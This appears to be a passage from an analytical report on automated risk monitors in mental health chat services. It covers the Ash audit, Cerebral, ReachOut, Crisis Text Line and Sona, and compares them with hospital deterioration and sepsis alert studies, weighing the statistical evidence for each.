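In 77 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the chatbot itself offered crisis resources. The other three involved self-harm rather than suicidal thoughts. In one, the user made an ambiguous reference to "SH" as the conversation ended. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no helpline. In the third, it talked a user through an urge to cut themselves, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone. That response may have helped the user more than a phone number would have, though the conversation still counts as a failure under the audit's rule.

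For an asynchronous monitor, the 80 misses matter more than the three failures. A chatbot that mentions a helpline does not alert a reviewer, so if Ash had relied on its classifier to alert one, no reviewer would have learned of any of the 80.

The audit does not show exactly what share of risky conversations the classifier caught, because clinicians did not review the 456 conversations that both systems flagged. The classifier caught 85% of the risky cases in the table if all 456 involved risk, and 74% if only half did. The true share could be even lower, because the table omits any cases that both systems missed.

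The random sample of 600 conversations was a way to look for such cases. Clinicians found risk in six of the conversations, and in all six the user had received crisis resources. Seeing no failures in 600 conversations does not mean that the failure rate is zero. By the *rule of three*, if something happens in none of *n* independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*.

The rule estimates the highest failure rate at which a sample with no failures would still be plausible. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the Ash sample, the upper limit is 3/600, or 0.5%.

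That figure is a share of all conversations, and 594 of the 600 involved no risk, so the safeguards could not have failed in them. A user in danger would want to know how often the safeguards fail people in danger, and the sample has only six such cases. The rule of three is too rough for six cases, so the exact calculation is needed, and it gives an upper limit of 39% for that failure rate.

By the same arithmetic, a tester needs about 3,000 safe conversations with no false flags to show with similar confidence that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than one safe conversation in 1,000. Areias and colleagues used 136 safe conversations, and ASTRA's entire test had 100 conversations, safe and unsafe combined.

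Four of the Ash audit's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and a fifth has received research funding from it. The conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data, and they may differ from those who refused. The audit measured whether crisis resources appeared on the screen, but not whether anyone called a helpline or received help from a person.

### How far do clinicians agree?

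All these scores compare a monitor with human judgments, and the humans do not always agree. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The five psychologists who labelled conversations for Areias and colleagues had an alpha of 0.79 on whether a conversation involved risk, but only 0.60 on which messages did.

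How researchers settle such disagreements can change a monitor's score. When Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as risky if even one psychologist thought so, 84% of the detector's flags for harm to others were right. When they required a majority instead, the figure fell to 55%. The results for self-harm hardly changed, so the psychologists seem to have had more trouble agreeing on harm to others.

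Five clinical experts also often disagreed when they independently labelled 200 segments of real conversations with a deployed mental health chatbot. The errors AI detectors made on the same segments closely matched the cases that had divided the experts. A better model cannot fix these errors if there is no agreed answer for it to learn.

Some disagreements disappear once people settle on a definition. In a small pilot described in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters' disagreements about crises were systematic, and each came from one of two questions of definition. A clinician later answered both in writing. An alternative reading would have raised the number of messages counted as crises from 18 to 26 out of 94. If an operator left those questions open, its measured sensitivity could change without any change to the monitor.

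Clinicians can still disagree when they have written rules. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) gave six trained clinicians a detailed guide for scoring how safely chatbots responded to simulated users. Three of them rated each conversation. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77, but at least one of the three dissented on a quarter of the ratings. In the most common disagreement, one clinician rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and another rated it as potentially very harmful. Judging a chatbot's behaviour is probably harder than deciding whether a user is at risk.

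The clinicians who audited Ash agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, perhaps because their task was simpler. They looked for any suicidal thoughts or self-harm and checked whether the chatbot had offered crisis resources. But a responder needs to know more than whether someone mentioned suicide. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, a study of the Israeli service Sahar, separated imminent risk from general suicide risk. A monitor with a single yes-or-no flag would put people with either kind of risk in the same queue.

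AI models can agree about which conversations are worrying and still produce very different workloads for reviewers. In *aipsy-judge*, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI screened 3,000 items for crises and reached an alpha of 0.80. Anthropic's Claude flagged 16.2% of the items and OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 10.7%, so reviewers relying on Claude would have had about 50% more flags to read. The right cut-off for an operator depends on what happens after an item is flagged.

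### Hints and private codes

People often hint at suicide, for example by giving away a pet or saying that everyone will soon have less to worry about. Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. (2026) found that all the language models they tested handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. ASTRA caught every sign of self-harm, subtle or not, but clinicians had invented its subtle examples and may have chosen hints that clinicians would recognise.

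AI-simulated users are not a reliable substitute for guarded people either. Bentley and colleagues instructed simulated users to be open about suicidal thoughts to varying degrees, but clinicians' ratings of their openness matched the instructions only 37% of the time. A monitor that does well on simulated conversations may therefore have been tested little on people who hold back.

Private codes are even harder to detect. A monitor that reads only the latest message would treat "black triangle" as a reference to a shape. Reading the whole conversation helps if the user explained the code earlier in it, but not if they explained it in a previous chat.

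A probe might do better than the live classifier that missed the Ash user's shapes and colours. A probe reads the chatbot's internal state, which the classifier could not access and which may have contained some trace of what the user meant. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites research in which probes defended better than language models against requests written in cipher. That research concerned people trying to misuse a chatbot, so it is only a hint that probes would work for someone in distress.

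Operators can also retrain a monitor on cases it missed. McKenzie and colleagues substantially improved their probes with as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would be used. Retraining could teach a monitor new slang for suicide that many users share, but not a code that one person has just made up.

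## Have monitors of written messages made responders act sooner?

Monitors of written messages have probably made responders act sooner, though the evidence is thin. Three services have waiting times from before and after they introduced or improved a monitor, and the waits fell at all three. They fell from hours to minutes at a telehealth company and a youth forum, and from eight minutes to three at a crisis text line. None of the services had a control group or checked whether hearing back sooner helped people.

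These monitors are four to ten years old, and today's language models would interpret the messages better. The findings on how staff reacted to the flags are less likely to be out of date.

### Cerebral's crisis team

Cerebral, the telehealth company that built CMD-1, already had a crisis response team. Its policy required staff who handled patients' messages to pass on any that suggested suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or thoughts of killing someone else. But those messages arrived among thousands about appointments and medication.

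CMD-1 collected new patient messages every ten minutes. It first filtered out messages that contained none of 275 crisis terms, such as "hopelessness" and "negative thoughts", which removed 92,676 of the 102,471 messages in October 2022. A logistic regression scored the rest, and CMD-1 posted the likely crises to the team's Slack channel with each message's text and the time it was sent.

CMD-1 flagged 97.5% of the true crises, which made up 0.55% of all messages. Its flags were correct 66% of the time, so nine of the roughly 27 flags the team received each day were false alarms. Ambiguous messages such as "I need help" were counted as crises, which made it easier for a flag to count as correct.

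Each post had two buttons, "appropriately flagged" and "inappropriately flagged". The specialist's choice went into a database that the developers could use to retrain the model. The measured delay ended when the specialist clicked one of the buttons.

Much of the median 8 to 11 minutes between message and post was spent waiting for the next ten-minute cycle. That wait averages five minutes for a message that arrives at a random moment, so something else, perhaps moving the data, took another three to six. The specialists typically added at most a minute, which suggests that someone was nearly always watching the channel.

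To decide how many false alarms were acceptable, Swaminathan and colleagues asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many harmless messages they would read to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing their answers, the group settled on 20, and the developers chose the threshold that minimised total errors when each missed crisis counted as much as 20 false alarms. Swaminathan told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the clinical teams who use a model should make this choice, not the people who build it. The specialists ended up reading only one false alarm for every two real crises, although the last few crises that a low threshold catches each bring more false alarms than the average.

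The workload also depends on who is writing. The developers had earlier tested CMD-1 on a set that included many messages from the week before a patient's recorded crisis, and it wrongly flagged 88% of the non-crisis messages. A service where every patient was that unwell would get many more false alarms than Cerebral did.

The fall from over nine hours to about nine minutes is less impressive than it looks, because the two figures measure different things. Nine hours was the average response time for all chat messages, including those about appointments, and staff may have dealt with suicidal messages sooner. A few messages left over a weekend can also raise an average a great deal, but they barely affect a median, which is what the later figure reports. The earlier figure also probably measured the time to a reply, and the later one the time to a button press. CMD-1 probably did save time,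 since crisis messages are unlikely to have reached a specialist within ten minutes before, but how much is unknown.

The 97.5% is probably too high as well, because Cerebral learned of a missed crisis only when support staff noticed the message and passed it on. It counted any crisis message that staff also overlooked as harmless.

### ReachOut's moderators

The best before-and-after data come from ReachOut, an Australian mental health service whose staff and trained young volunteers moderate a forum for people aged 14 to 25. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* (Milne, McCabe and Calvo, 2019) tracked the moderators' replies from July 2012 to October 2017.

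In August 2016 ReachOut gave its moderators a tool that put one of four labels on every new post. Moderators could leave green posts to other members. Amber posts needed a moderator only if no member replied, red posts needed one as soon as possible, and a crisis label meant that someone was at risk of harm. A sidebar listed the amber, red and crisis posts that no moderator had answered. The moderators had the tool for almost four months without any guidance before ReachOut trained them.

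The researchers also ran the tool on the older posts so they could compare posts with the same label across all three periods. The table gives the median time to a moderator's first reply and, in brackets, the share of posts that got one.

| Label | Before the tool | Tool only | Tool and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 2 h 23 min (80.6%) | 47 min (81.1%) | 29 min (81.6%) |
| Red | 2 h 10 min (75.8%) | 42 min (65.5%) | 26 min (80.1%) |
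| Amber | 2 h 9 min (65.2%) | 33 min (59.7%) | 30 min (76.5%) |
| Green | 38 min (33.6%) | 22 min (21.6%) | 33 min (44.1%) |

By Milne and colleagues' own counts, moderators answered 5,322 of 6,955 amber posts after training, which is 76.5%. The published figure is 60.2%, and the paper explains why the rate fell. But 60.2% comes from dividing 5,322 by 8,835, the number of amber posts in the first period. A rise would also fit their statistical model, in which training increased the odds of a reply to an amber post by a factor of 1.8.

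Before the tool was introduced, moderators answered green posts sooner than crisis posts, because they tended to reply to green ones quickly or not at all. Afterwards, the long waits for crisis posts got shorter, but the share that moderators answered barely changed, and about one in five still got no reply from them. Some of the people who wrote those posts may have had replies from other members or trainee moderators, which the study did not count, and the tool may have mislabelled some of the posts.

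It is unclear whether the tool caused the faster replies. The first period lasted four years, and much besides the tool may have changed by the end of it. New volunteers joined at about the time of the training. Replies to green posts also sped up when the tool arrived, though it gave moderators no reason to answer those faster. The middle period had only 37 crisis posts, and moderators answered 30 of them.

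The differences between labels still suggest that the tool helped. Most of the improvement came before the new volunteers joined. In those first months, the median wait fell by about two-thirds or more for posts in the sidebar and by 42% for green posts. After training, replies to crisis posts got even faster while replies to green posts slowed again, as one would expect if the sidebar was redirecting the moderators' attention.

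Milne and colleagues also used statistical models to account for how many moderators and members were active around the time of each post. Whether a crisis post got a reply depended mainly on the number of moderators active at that moment, and each extra moderator multiplied the odds of a reply by about 1.7. Neither the tool nor the training made a detectable difference. The number of active moderators was also the strongest predictor of how fast replies came. The paper is inconsistent about whether the tool sped up replies to crisis posts as well. The abstract says that it did not, after accounting for activity, but the results section reports a significant effect.

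These models may underestimate the tool's effect. A moderator who replies to a post counts as active, so the measure of staffing partly reflects replies. If the tool encouraged moderators to spend more time on the forum, that benefit would also appear in the models as an effect of staffing.

Moderators who trust the to-do list in the sidebar may also stop looking elsewhere, which would make them more likely than before to miss a crisis post with a green label. ReachOut set the tool to include doubtful posts and let ordinary members add urgent ones to the list, but the study did not measure how many urgent posts moderators missed.

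### Crisis Text Line's queue

Crisis Text Line, an American service with volunteer counsellors, uses its monitor to decide whom to answer first. Everyone in the queue has already asked to talk to a person, so the counsellors don't have to trace anyone or persuade them to talk.

When Crisis Text Line began in 2013, its software searched each texter's opening messages for about 50 words, including "die" and "cut", and moved any match to the top of the queue. The service's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* gives examples of errors, such as moving "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" to the top but not "I am walking towards the bridge". On more than 45,000 new conversations, a model trained on counsellors' own risk ratings produced 52% fewer false alarms and reduced the miss rate by 13%.

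By December 2017 a neural network had taken over ranking messages at Crisis Text Line. It identified 86% of the people at severe and imminent risk, according to the organisation's *Detecting Crisis*. One evening that month, a viral Instagram post brought in record numbers of texters, and one of them wrote that they had taken an overdose. The model moved the message to the top of the queue, a counsellor answered within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the texter within the hour.

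Swaminathan and colleagues cite figures that are better evidence of the usual wait than a single rescue. The median wait for high-risk texters fell from 8 minutes to 3. The slowest quarter had waited at least 35 minutes, and this threshold fell to 11. Crisis Text Line also said it was "positioned" to serve 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes, which sounds more like a projection than a measurement.

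Moving one texter up a queue makes others wait longer, because the number of counsellors stays the same. Suppose 30 people are waiting and a counsellor becomes free every minute. Moving the last person to the front saves that person 29 minutes and makes each of the others wait one minute longer. This is well worth doing if the person is in danger, but every false alarm at the front delays the real emergencies behind it. Crisis Text Line saw the most texters at imminent risk between midnight and 4 a.m., so mistakes would matter most then. Neither of its accounts gives the extra time everyone else waited.

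### Talkspace's alerts to therapists

Talkspace, an online therapy company, uses a monitor to scan the messages patients send to their therapists. If it detects a risk of self-harm or suicide, it sends an urgent alert to the patient's own therapist rather than to a separate crisis team. The therapist already knows the patient, so the alert should need less explaining than one sent to a stranger.

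Talkspace's research is about detection. *Just in time crisis response* (Bantilan, Malgaroli and colleagues, 2021) trained a model on 85,216 sentences from patients' messages and reports an AUC of 0.83, which means the model scores a randomly chosen risky sentence above a randomly chosen safe one 83% of the time. Talkspace (2023) described this result as "83% accuracy", which is a different measure. Neither number measures how often an alert will be right.

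Talkspace said in 2023 that the monitor had flagged about 32,000 people since 2019. In an internal survey, 83% of its providers found the alerts useful. More than half of the flagged people who stayed in treatment improved, but that figure excludes people who left and has no comparison group. The company did not publish response times.

Talkspace has thousands of therapists, so each one probably sees only a few alerts a year and is unlikely to tire of them. But an urgent alert can easily arrive while the therapist is asleep or with another patient. Talkspace says it is "not a crisis response service". In its current description, *AI supports high-quality, human-first care*, the alert still goes to the therapist, and the company mentions nobody who steps in if the therapist does not see it.

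### Supportiv and Sona

Supportiv runs anonymous group chats for up to five people, with a trained moderator in each. A small language model flags messages that may be suicidal, and the moderator asks the person, "Do you want to kill yourself right now?" *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026) covers 169,181 chats from 2024. Among people who said yes or could not promise to stay safe, the model had flagged the danger before the moderator asked in 81% of cases, and the moderator asked an average of 71 seconds after the flag.

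The moderators were already reading the chat, so they might have responded just as quickly without the model. The study, whose authors are all current or former Supportiv employees, did not compare response times with and without it. Moderators did respond quickly, even though they judged only 46% of the model's flags to be correct. A false flag takes little effort to check when the reviewer is already in the conversation and can ask the person directly.

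People at high risk then waited an average of about four more minutes between the moderator's last assessment question and the referral. The moderator and the other members often kept talking to them during that time. The referral was a page of links to crisis lines and emergency services, so the person in danger again had to take the last step of contacting one.

The mental health chatbot Sona has a monitor much like the one in the invented case of the woman writing at 23:10. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested Sona with adults recruited through research-participant websites. The first group, 624 people in April 2026, filled in a depression questionnaire that asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. Any answer to that question other than "not at all" alerted clinicians on Slack, and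 one of them phoned the participant. For the second group, 650 people in July, a large language model also read each conversation after it ended and could raise an alert.

The clinicians responded quickly, with a median time from alert to first contact attempt of about five minutes in the first group and seven in the second, although the second figure covers only 91 of 284 alerts. But they reached just 25 of the 81 people they tried to contact in the first group (31%) and 73 of 172 in the second (42%), where they also sent text messages. Texting probably helped, as it accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts, but the second group also had more severe symptoms at the start, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

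Many of the people the clinicians never reached were still using the app. In the second group, 55 of the 99 talked with Sona again after the day of their first alert. They might have answered a clinician who wrote to them in the app.

The most serious case began with an alert from the questionnaire. The clinicians telephoned, emailed and texted, and got no answer. Thirty days later the person set off another alert. They again did not answer the phone, but they replied to a text and described concrete plans for suicide. The clinician could not reach the emergency contact and called the county crisis service, which sent the police. The person told the officers they did not intend to die. The study measured response time only up to the first attempt at contact, so it could record a prompt response to the first alert even though nobody reached the person for a month.

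It was the only one of 71 completed assessments in which someone reported thoughts of killing themselves at that moment. Another 30 found no recent suicidal thoughts and no past attempt.

The timings also come mostly from hours when clinicians were expecting alerts. In the second group, clinicians worked around the clock from Monday to Friday. The researchers gave out the first questionnaire only during those hours, but people can talk to a chatbot at any time. Eight of the 50 alerts from conversations came at a weekend, compared with 3 of the 234 from questionnaires.

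Seven people who had set off alerts gave interviews. Those who described the contact generally welcomed it, but several were surprised that a person had contacted them, even though the app had told them this might happen. One was uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to a stranger who called "out of the blue". The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* describes another project, which contacted people whose online posts suggested suicidal thoughts, and 69.8% of the responses were positive. That percentage excludes people who did not respond, and in the Sona study most of the people contacted did not.

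### Staff who were there to respond

The services that responded quickly all had people whose job was to deal with flags or look after the conversations. Cerebral had crisis specialists, Crisis Text Line had counsellors watching the queue day and night, and Supportiv had a moderator in every chat. At ReachOut, replies came sooner during hours when more moderators were around.

These teams also had few flags to handle. CMD-1 produced 27 a day, ReachOut's sidebar received about 29 a day after training, and Supportiv's model flagged about 75 chats a day, spread across many moderators. A team reviewing conversations at ChatGPT's scale could face more than a hundred flags a minute.

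Someone also has to take responsibility for each alert, because in a shared channel every clinician can assume that a colleague is handling it. At Sona, the first clinician to act put an "eyes" emoji on the alert, and the system kept sending reminders until someone had recorded what happened. All 365 alerts in the two groups ended with a documented outcome. *A Digital Approach for Addressing Suicidal Ideation and Behaviors* describes a similar rule for questionnaire alerts at Innowell, a platform for youth mental health services. A red triangle appears beside the patient's name on the clinician's dashboard, and the clinician resolves it by recording what they did. But clinicians have to open the dashboard to see the triangle. NeuroFlow, whose word filter scans journal entries, immediately sends the user crisis resources and has trained coordinators contact them.

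The link between staffing and speed could partly reflect which services publish their timings. A company whose alerts sat unread for days would have little reason to publish, so the services in the literature are probably better staffed than most. Still, staff alone were not enough. Cerebral had its crisis team before CMD-1. ReachOut's moderators were already answering four in five crisis posts, but half of those replies took more than two hours.

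## When have hospital deterioration alerts improved outcomes?

Several hospital alert systems have probably saved lives. The best evidence comes from two large randomised trials, one in the United States and one in Saudi Arabia, and from a study of 19 Californian hospitals. Other alerts made no measurable difference, and at two American hospitals more patients died when their clinicians received alerts than when they did not.

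Most of the results fit the popular explanation that alerts improve outcomes when a named person has to respond in a set way, but hardly any studies have tested this by changing only the response.

### Kaiser's remote nurses

The health system Kaiser Permanente runs a programme called Advance Alert Monitor at its 21 hospitals in Northern California. Every hour, software uses each ward patient's laboratory results, vital signs and medical history to estimate the chance that the patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. It issues an alert when that chance reaches 8%. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that alerts at this threshold identify 49% of the patients who deteriorate, with one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

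Ward staff do not see the alerts. They go to specially trained nurses in a remote centre, who read the patient's record and decide whether to call the rapid response nurse at the hospital. Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020) explains that this spares bedside staff unnecessary interruptions. Slides from Kaiser Permanente give a deadline for each step, counted from the alert:

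1. Within one hour, the remote nurse reviews the record and calls the rapid response nurse.
2. Within three hours, the rapid response nurse talks to the bedside nurse, has the vital signs taken again and calls the patient's physician.
3. Within six hours, the physician evaluates the patient and tells the team the plan.

The remote nurse then checks the record to see whether all this happened. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), from the US government health research agency AHRQ, reports over 90% compliance among rapid response nurses, measured by whether they documented their assessment and action within three hours. In a chat service, the remote nurse would correspond to the reviewer and the rapid response nurse to the responder.

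*What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) reports that the programme handles about 16,000 alerts a year, which is about two a day at each hospital. Each hospital has the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid response nurses, enough to keep one on duty around the clock, and these nurses have no regular patients of their own. One of them estimated that about 20% of the alerts "turn out to be real". Even if only 20% are real, a nurse who gets two alerts a day can check them all, which would not be possible with two hundred a day.

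Kaiser switched the programme on at 19 hospitals, one or a few at a time, between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues studied 43,949 hospital stays in which a patient's score reached the threshold. The programme was running during 15,487 of these stays, but not during the other 28,462, when nobody received an alert. Patients died within 30 days of reaching the threshold in 15.8% of the stays with the programme and 20.4% of those without it. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and for trends over time, the researchers estimated that the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

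The extra attention does not seem to have harmed other patients. Among those who never reached the threshold, the relative risk of death was 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02).

The main weakness is that only the first three hospitals joined in random order. Programme patients also came later on average, because each hospital supplied comparison patients before it joined and programme patients afterwards. The crude death rate fell at all 19 hospitals, but a general improvement in care could also have caused this. The statistical model adjusted for a trend shared by all the hospitals, though not for changes that came with the programme, such as a new interest in deteriorating patients.

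It is also unclear how the programme saved lives. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant difference in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave or how often patients changed their wishes about resuscitation. The study could not show exactly what clinicians did after an alert or when, so staff may have given the same treatments earlier. The researchers accept that a broad change in hospital culture may explain the lower mortality instead.

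The programme seems to have changed conversations about dying. Fewer patients died without a referral to palliative care. At the first three hospitals to use a later version of the system, staff recorded who should make decisions for the patient in 76% to 95% of cases, compared with 40% to 47% for similar patients elsewhere. These changes improved care but are unlikely to explain the lower mortality.

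### Stanford's nurse and physician huddle

The Epic Deterioration Index is an early warning score that comes with Epic, a medical records system that many American hospitals use. It runs from 0 to 100 and updates every 15 minutes. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied its use on four general medical wards at Stanford Hospital. When a patient's score reached 65, the patient's nurse and physician both got an alert asking them to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive action. They did not have to take any specific action for the patient.

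Patients who score above 65 are sicker than those who score below it, so simply comparing the two groups would make the alerts look harmful. The researchers therefore used a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. A patient whose highest score was 65.2 set off an alert and one whose highest score was 64.8 did not, but the two were about equally ill, and one slightly different pulse reading might have reversed which of them set off the alert.

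In practice there are too few patients so close to the cut-off, so the researchers used everyone within seven points of it. They fitted one line to the outcomes of patients below 65 and another to those above, and measured the gap between the two lines at 65:

effect = (event rate as the score approaches 65 from above) − (event rate as it approaches 65 from below)

If illness rises smoothly with the score, the event rate should too, and any sudden drop at 65 is the effect of the alert.

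Of the 9,938 patients on these wards, 963 were close enough to the alert cut-off to be included in the analysis. At the cut-off, the alerts lowered the chance of an event (a call to the rapid response team, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) by 10.4 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

The method passed several checks. Patients' age and chronic illness did not jump at a score of 65, and scores did not cluster on one side of it. The researchers also repeated the analysis with patients whose clinicians had not received alerts, where there should have been no effect. They estimated a rise of 2.7 points, with an interval that included zero (from a fall of 3.7 to a rise of 9.1).

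The estimate is still fragile, because the interval included zero when the researchers added patients who scored more than nine points from the cut-off. The result also applies only to patients who score about 65, and much sicker patients might benefit more or less from an alert. The estimated effect on deaths in hospital was a fall of 0.4 percentage points, but the interval ran from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6, so the study could not have detected a realistic effect.

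The choice of outcome is also a problem. A nurse and a physician who have just met about a patient may see no need to call the rapid response team, so some of the fall may reflect a change in who helped patients rather than fewer patients getting worse.

### Alerts sent straight to the rapid response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, used the same index but sent the most urgent alerts automatically to its rapid response teams. Its study, published in July 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Callahan (2026) reported for the TV channel News 12 that the share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the system to 18.6% afterwards. The adjusted odds of death fell by 18%.

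The share of high-risk stays with a call to the rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* (2026), and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The rise in calls was a sign of success in New Jersey, even though a fall in calls was part of the success at Stanford. Deaths are a better measure because they mean the same thing whatever a hospital's policy on calling for help.

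The New Jersey figures compare one period with an earlier one, so anything else that changed between the two could have contributed. The odds of death fell by about 24% based on crude death rates, but by 18% after adjusting for patients' risk, so some of the apparent improvement came from treating less severely ill patients. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the researchers credited the combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the medical record and the automatic calls. The study cannot show how much each one contributed.

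An earlier British study, Subbe, Duller and Bellomo's *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (2017), had a similar design and result. It introduced a system that sent abnormal vital signs from two ward areas to the rapid response team. Notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). The study did not compare these results with wards that lacked the system over the same months.

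The one randomised trial of this arrangement found a much smaller benefit. Kollef and colleagues (2014), in *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, studied 571 patients in St Louis whose records had set off an alert. For half of them, a rapid response nurse received the alert and went to assess the patient. Those patients left hospital about a day sooner on average but were no less likely to go to intensive care or to die.

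The trial was far too small to show whether such alerts save lives. About 7.7% of its control group died, and at that rate a trial would need nearly 14,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 16% fall in deaths, the size of the effect at Kaiser. The result is therefore compatible with either a benefit like Kaiser's or no benefit.

### Alerts and scores for the whole team

CHARTwatch, an early warning system at St Michael's Hospital in Toronto, runs every hour on the general medicine wards. When it classifies a patient as high-risk, it alerts the medical team and the charge nurse, who runs the ward during a shift, on phones they carry day and night. *From compute to care* describes two further channels. The physicians' patient list shows each patient's risk group, and charge nurses get an email about all their patients twice a day. Staff also have a set pathway for the care of high-risk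 patients.

Miller (2024), writing for the University of Toronto, reported that unanticipated deaths fell 26% after a hospital introduced CHARTwatch. The share of patients who died without being in palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, an adjusted relative risk of 0.74. The confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.00, so the result was of borderline statistical significance.

Results from the study's comparison group weaken the 26% claim. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study covered 13,649 general medicine admissions and 8,470 admissions to specialist medical wards that had no alerts. Deaths fell slightly on the specialist wards too. A *difference-in-differences* analysis, which subtracts the change on the comparison wards from the change on the wards with alerts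 to remove the effect of anything common to both, gave a relative risk of 0.79, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.45. CHARTwatch may well have saved lives, but the 26% figure doesn't account for the change on the comparison wards, and the estimate that does is too imprecise to rule out harm.

CONCERN, an American system, calculates a risk score from patterns in nurses' behavior, such as how often they check on a patient and how much they write in the record. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to do more of both, sometimes before the vital signs have changed. Colleagues seldom read these notes, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. CONCERN shows the score to the whole care team, mainly so that physicians and nurses become aware of the worry and talk about it.

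The CONCERN trial randomly assigned 74 hospital units to have the score or not, and covered about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death per 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with the score (hazard ratio 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.78). Patients in units with the score also went home sooner.

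This is the largest reduction in deaths in any of the big studies, and it came from a display that did not require anyone to act, which is a reason for some caution. Randomising units instead of patients also leaves more room for chance differences, because a few units with unusually sick patients can affect the average. Staff also knew which units had the score.

Unplanned moves to intensive care rose by about 25% in the units with the score, although the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed reducing these moves among its aims. Getting more patients to intensive care in time may be how the score saved lives, in which case the trial's planners were wrong to expect fewer moves. Similarly, Edelson and colleagues mention that after hospitals introduced an early version of eCART, another warning score,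 staff moved patients to intensive care more often and earlier, and fewer high-risk patients died.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients with it need antibiotics quickly. A sepsis alert therefore has an advantage over a general warning of danger, because it also suggests a treatment.

The largest randomised trial of sepsis alerts is SCREEN, which Arabi and colleagues (2024) report in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*. It covered 60,055 patients on 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals. The alert fired when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Nurses then had to assess the patient and tell the physician.

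Groups of wards switched the alerts on in random order until all wards had them, which is called a *stepped-wedge* design. Kaiser's rollout was similar, but its order was not random. The relative risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93), almost the same as Kaiser's. The trial ran from 2019 to 2021, so the Covid-19 pandemic began partway through. More wards had alerts later in the trial, so the result depends on how well the statistical model separated the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

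TREWS, a sepsis system at five American hospitals, prompts a clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert. During its evaluation, the system monitored 590,736 patients, and the analysis included 6,877 who had sepsis and an alert. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital was 18.7% lower (9.4% to 27.0%) than when nobody did.

This comparison does not show that TREWS reduced deaths by 18.7%, because every patient in it had an alert and the two groups differed in how their clinicians behaved afterwards. Clinicians are likely to confirm an alert sooner on a quiet shift or when the diagnosis is obvious, and patients probably do better then, with or without an alert. The bias could also go the other way, since clinicians may hurry most for the sickest patients. The researchers adjusted for severity of illness, but medical records contain little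 information about how busy or attentive a clinician was. The same problems would arise if the operator of a conversation monitor compared users whom responders reached quickly with those they reached late or never.

Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, describe a stronger but much smaller study by Tarabichi and colleagues, who randomised 598 emergency patients with sepsis. For half of them, a flag appeared in the record and the department's pharmacist received a notification. Those patients got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

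The alerts in that trial came from the Epic Sepsis Model, which had done badly in an independent test. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied it to 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At a commonly used threshold, it would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays, yet it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were right. An alert could have made the most difference for patients whom the model flagged and whose clinicians had been slow to give antibiotics, but these were just 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

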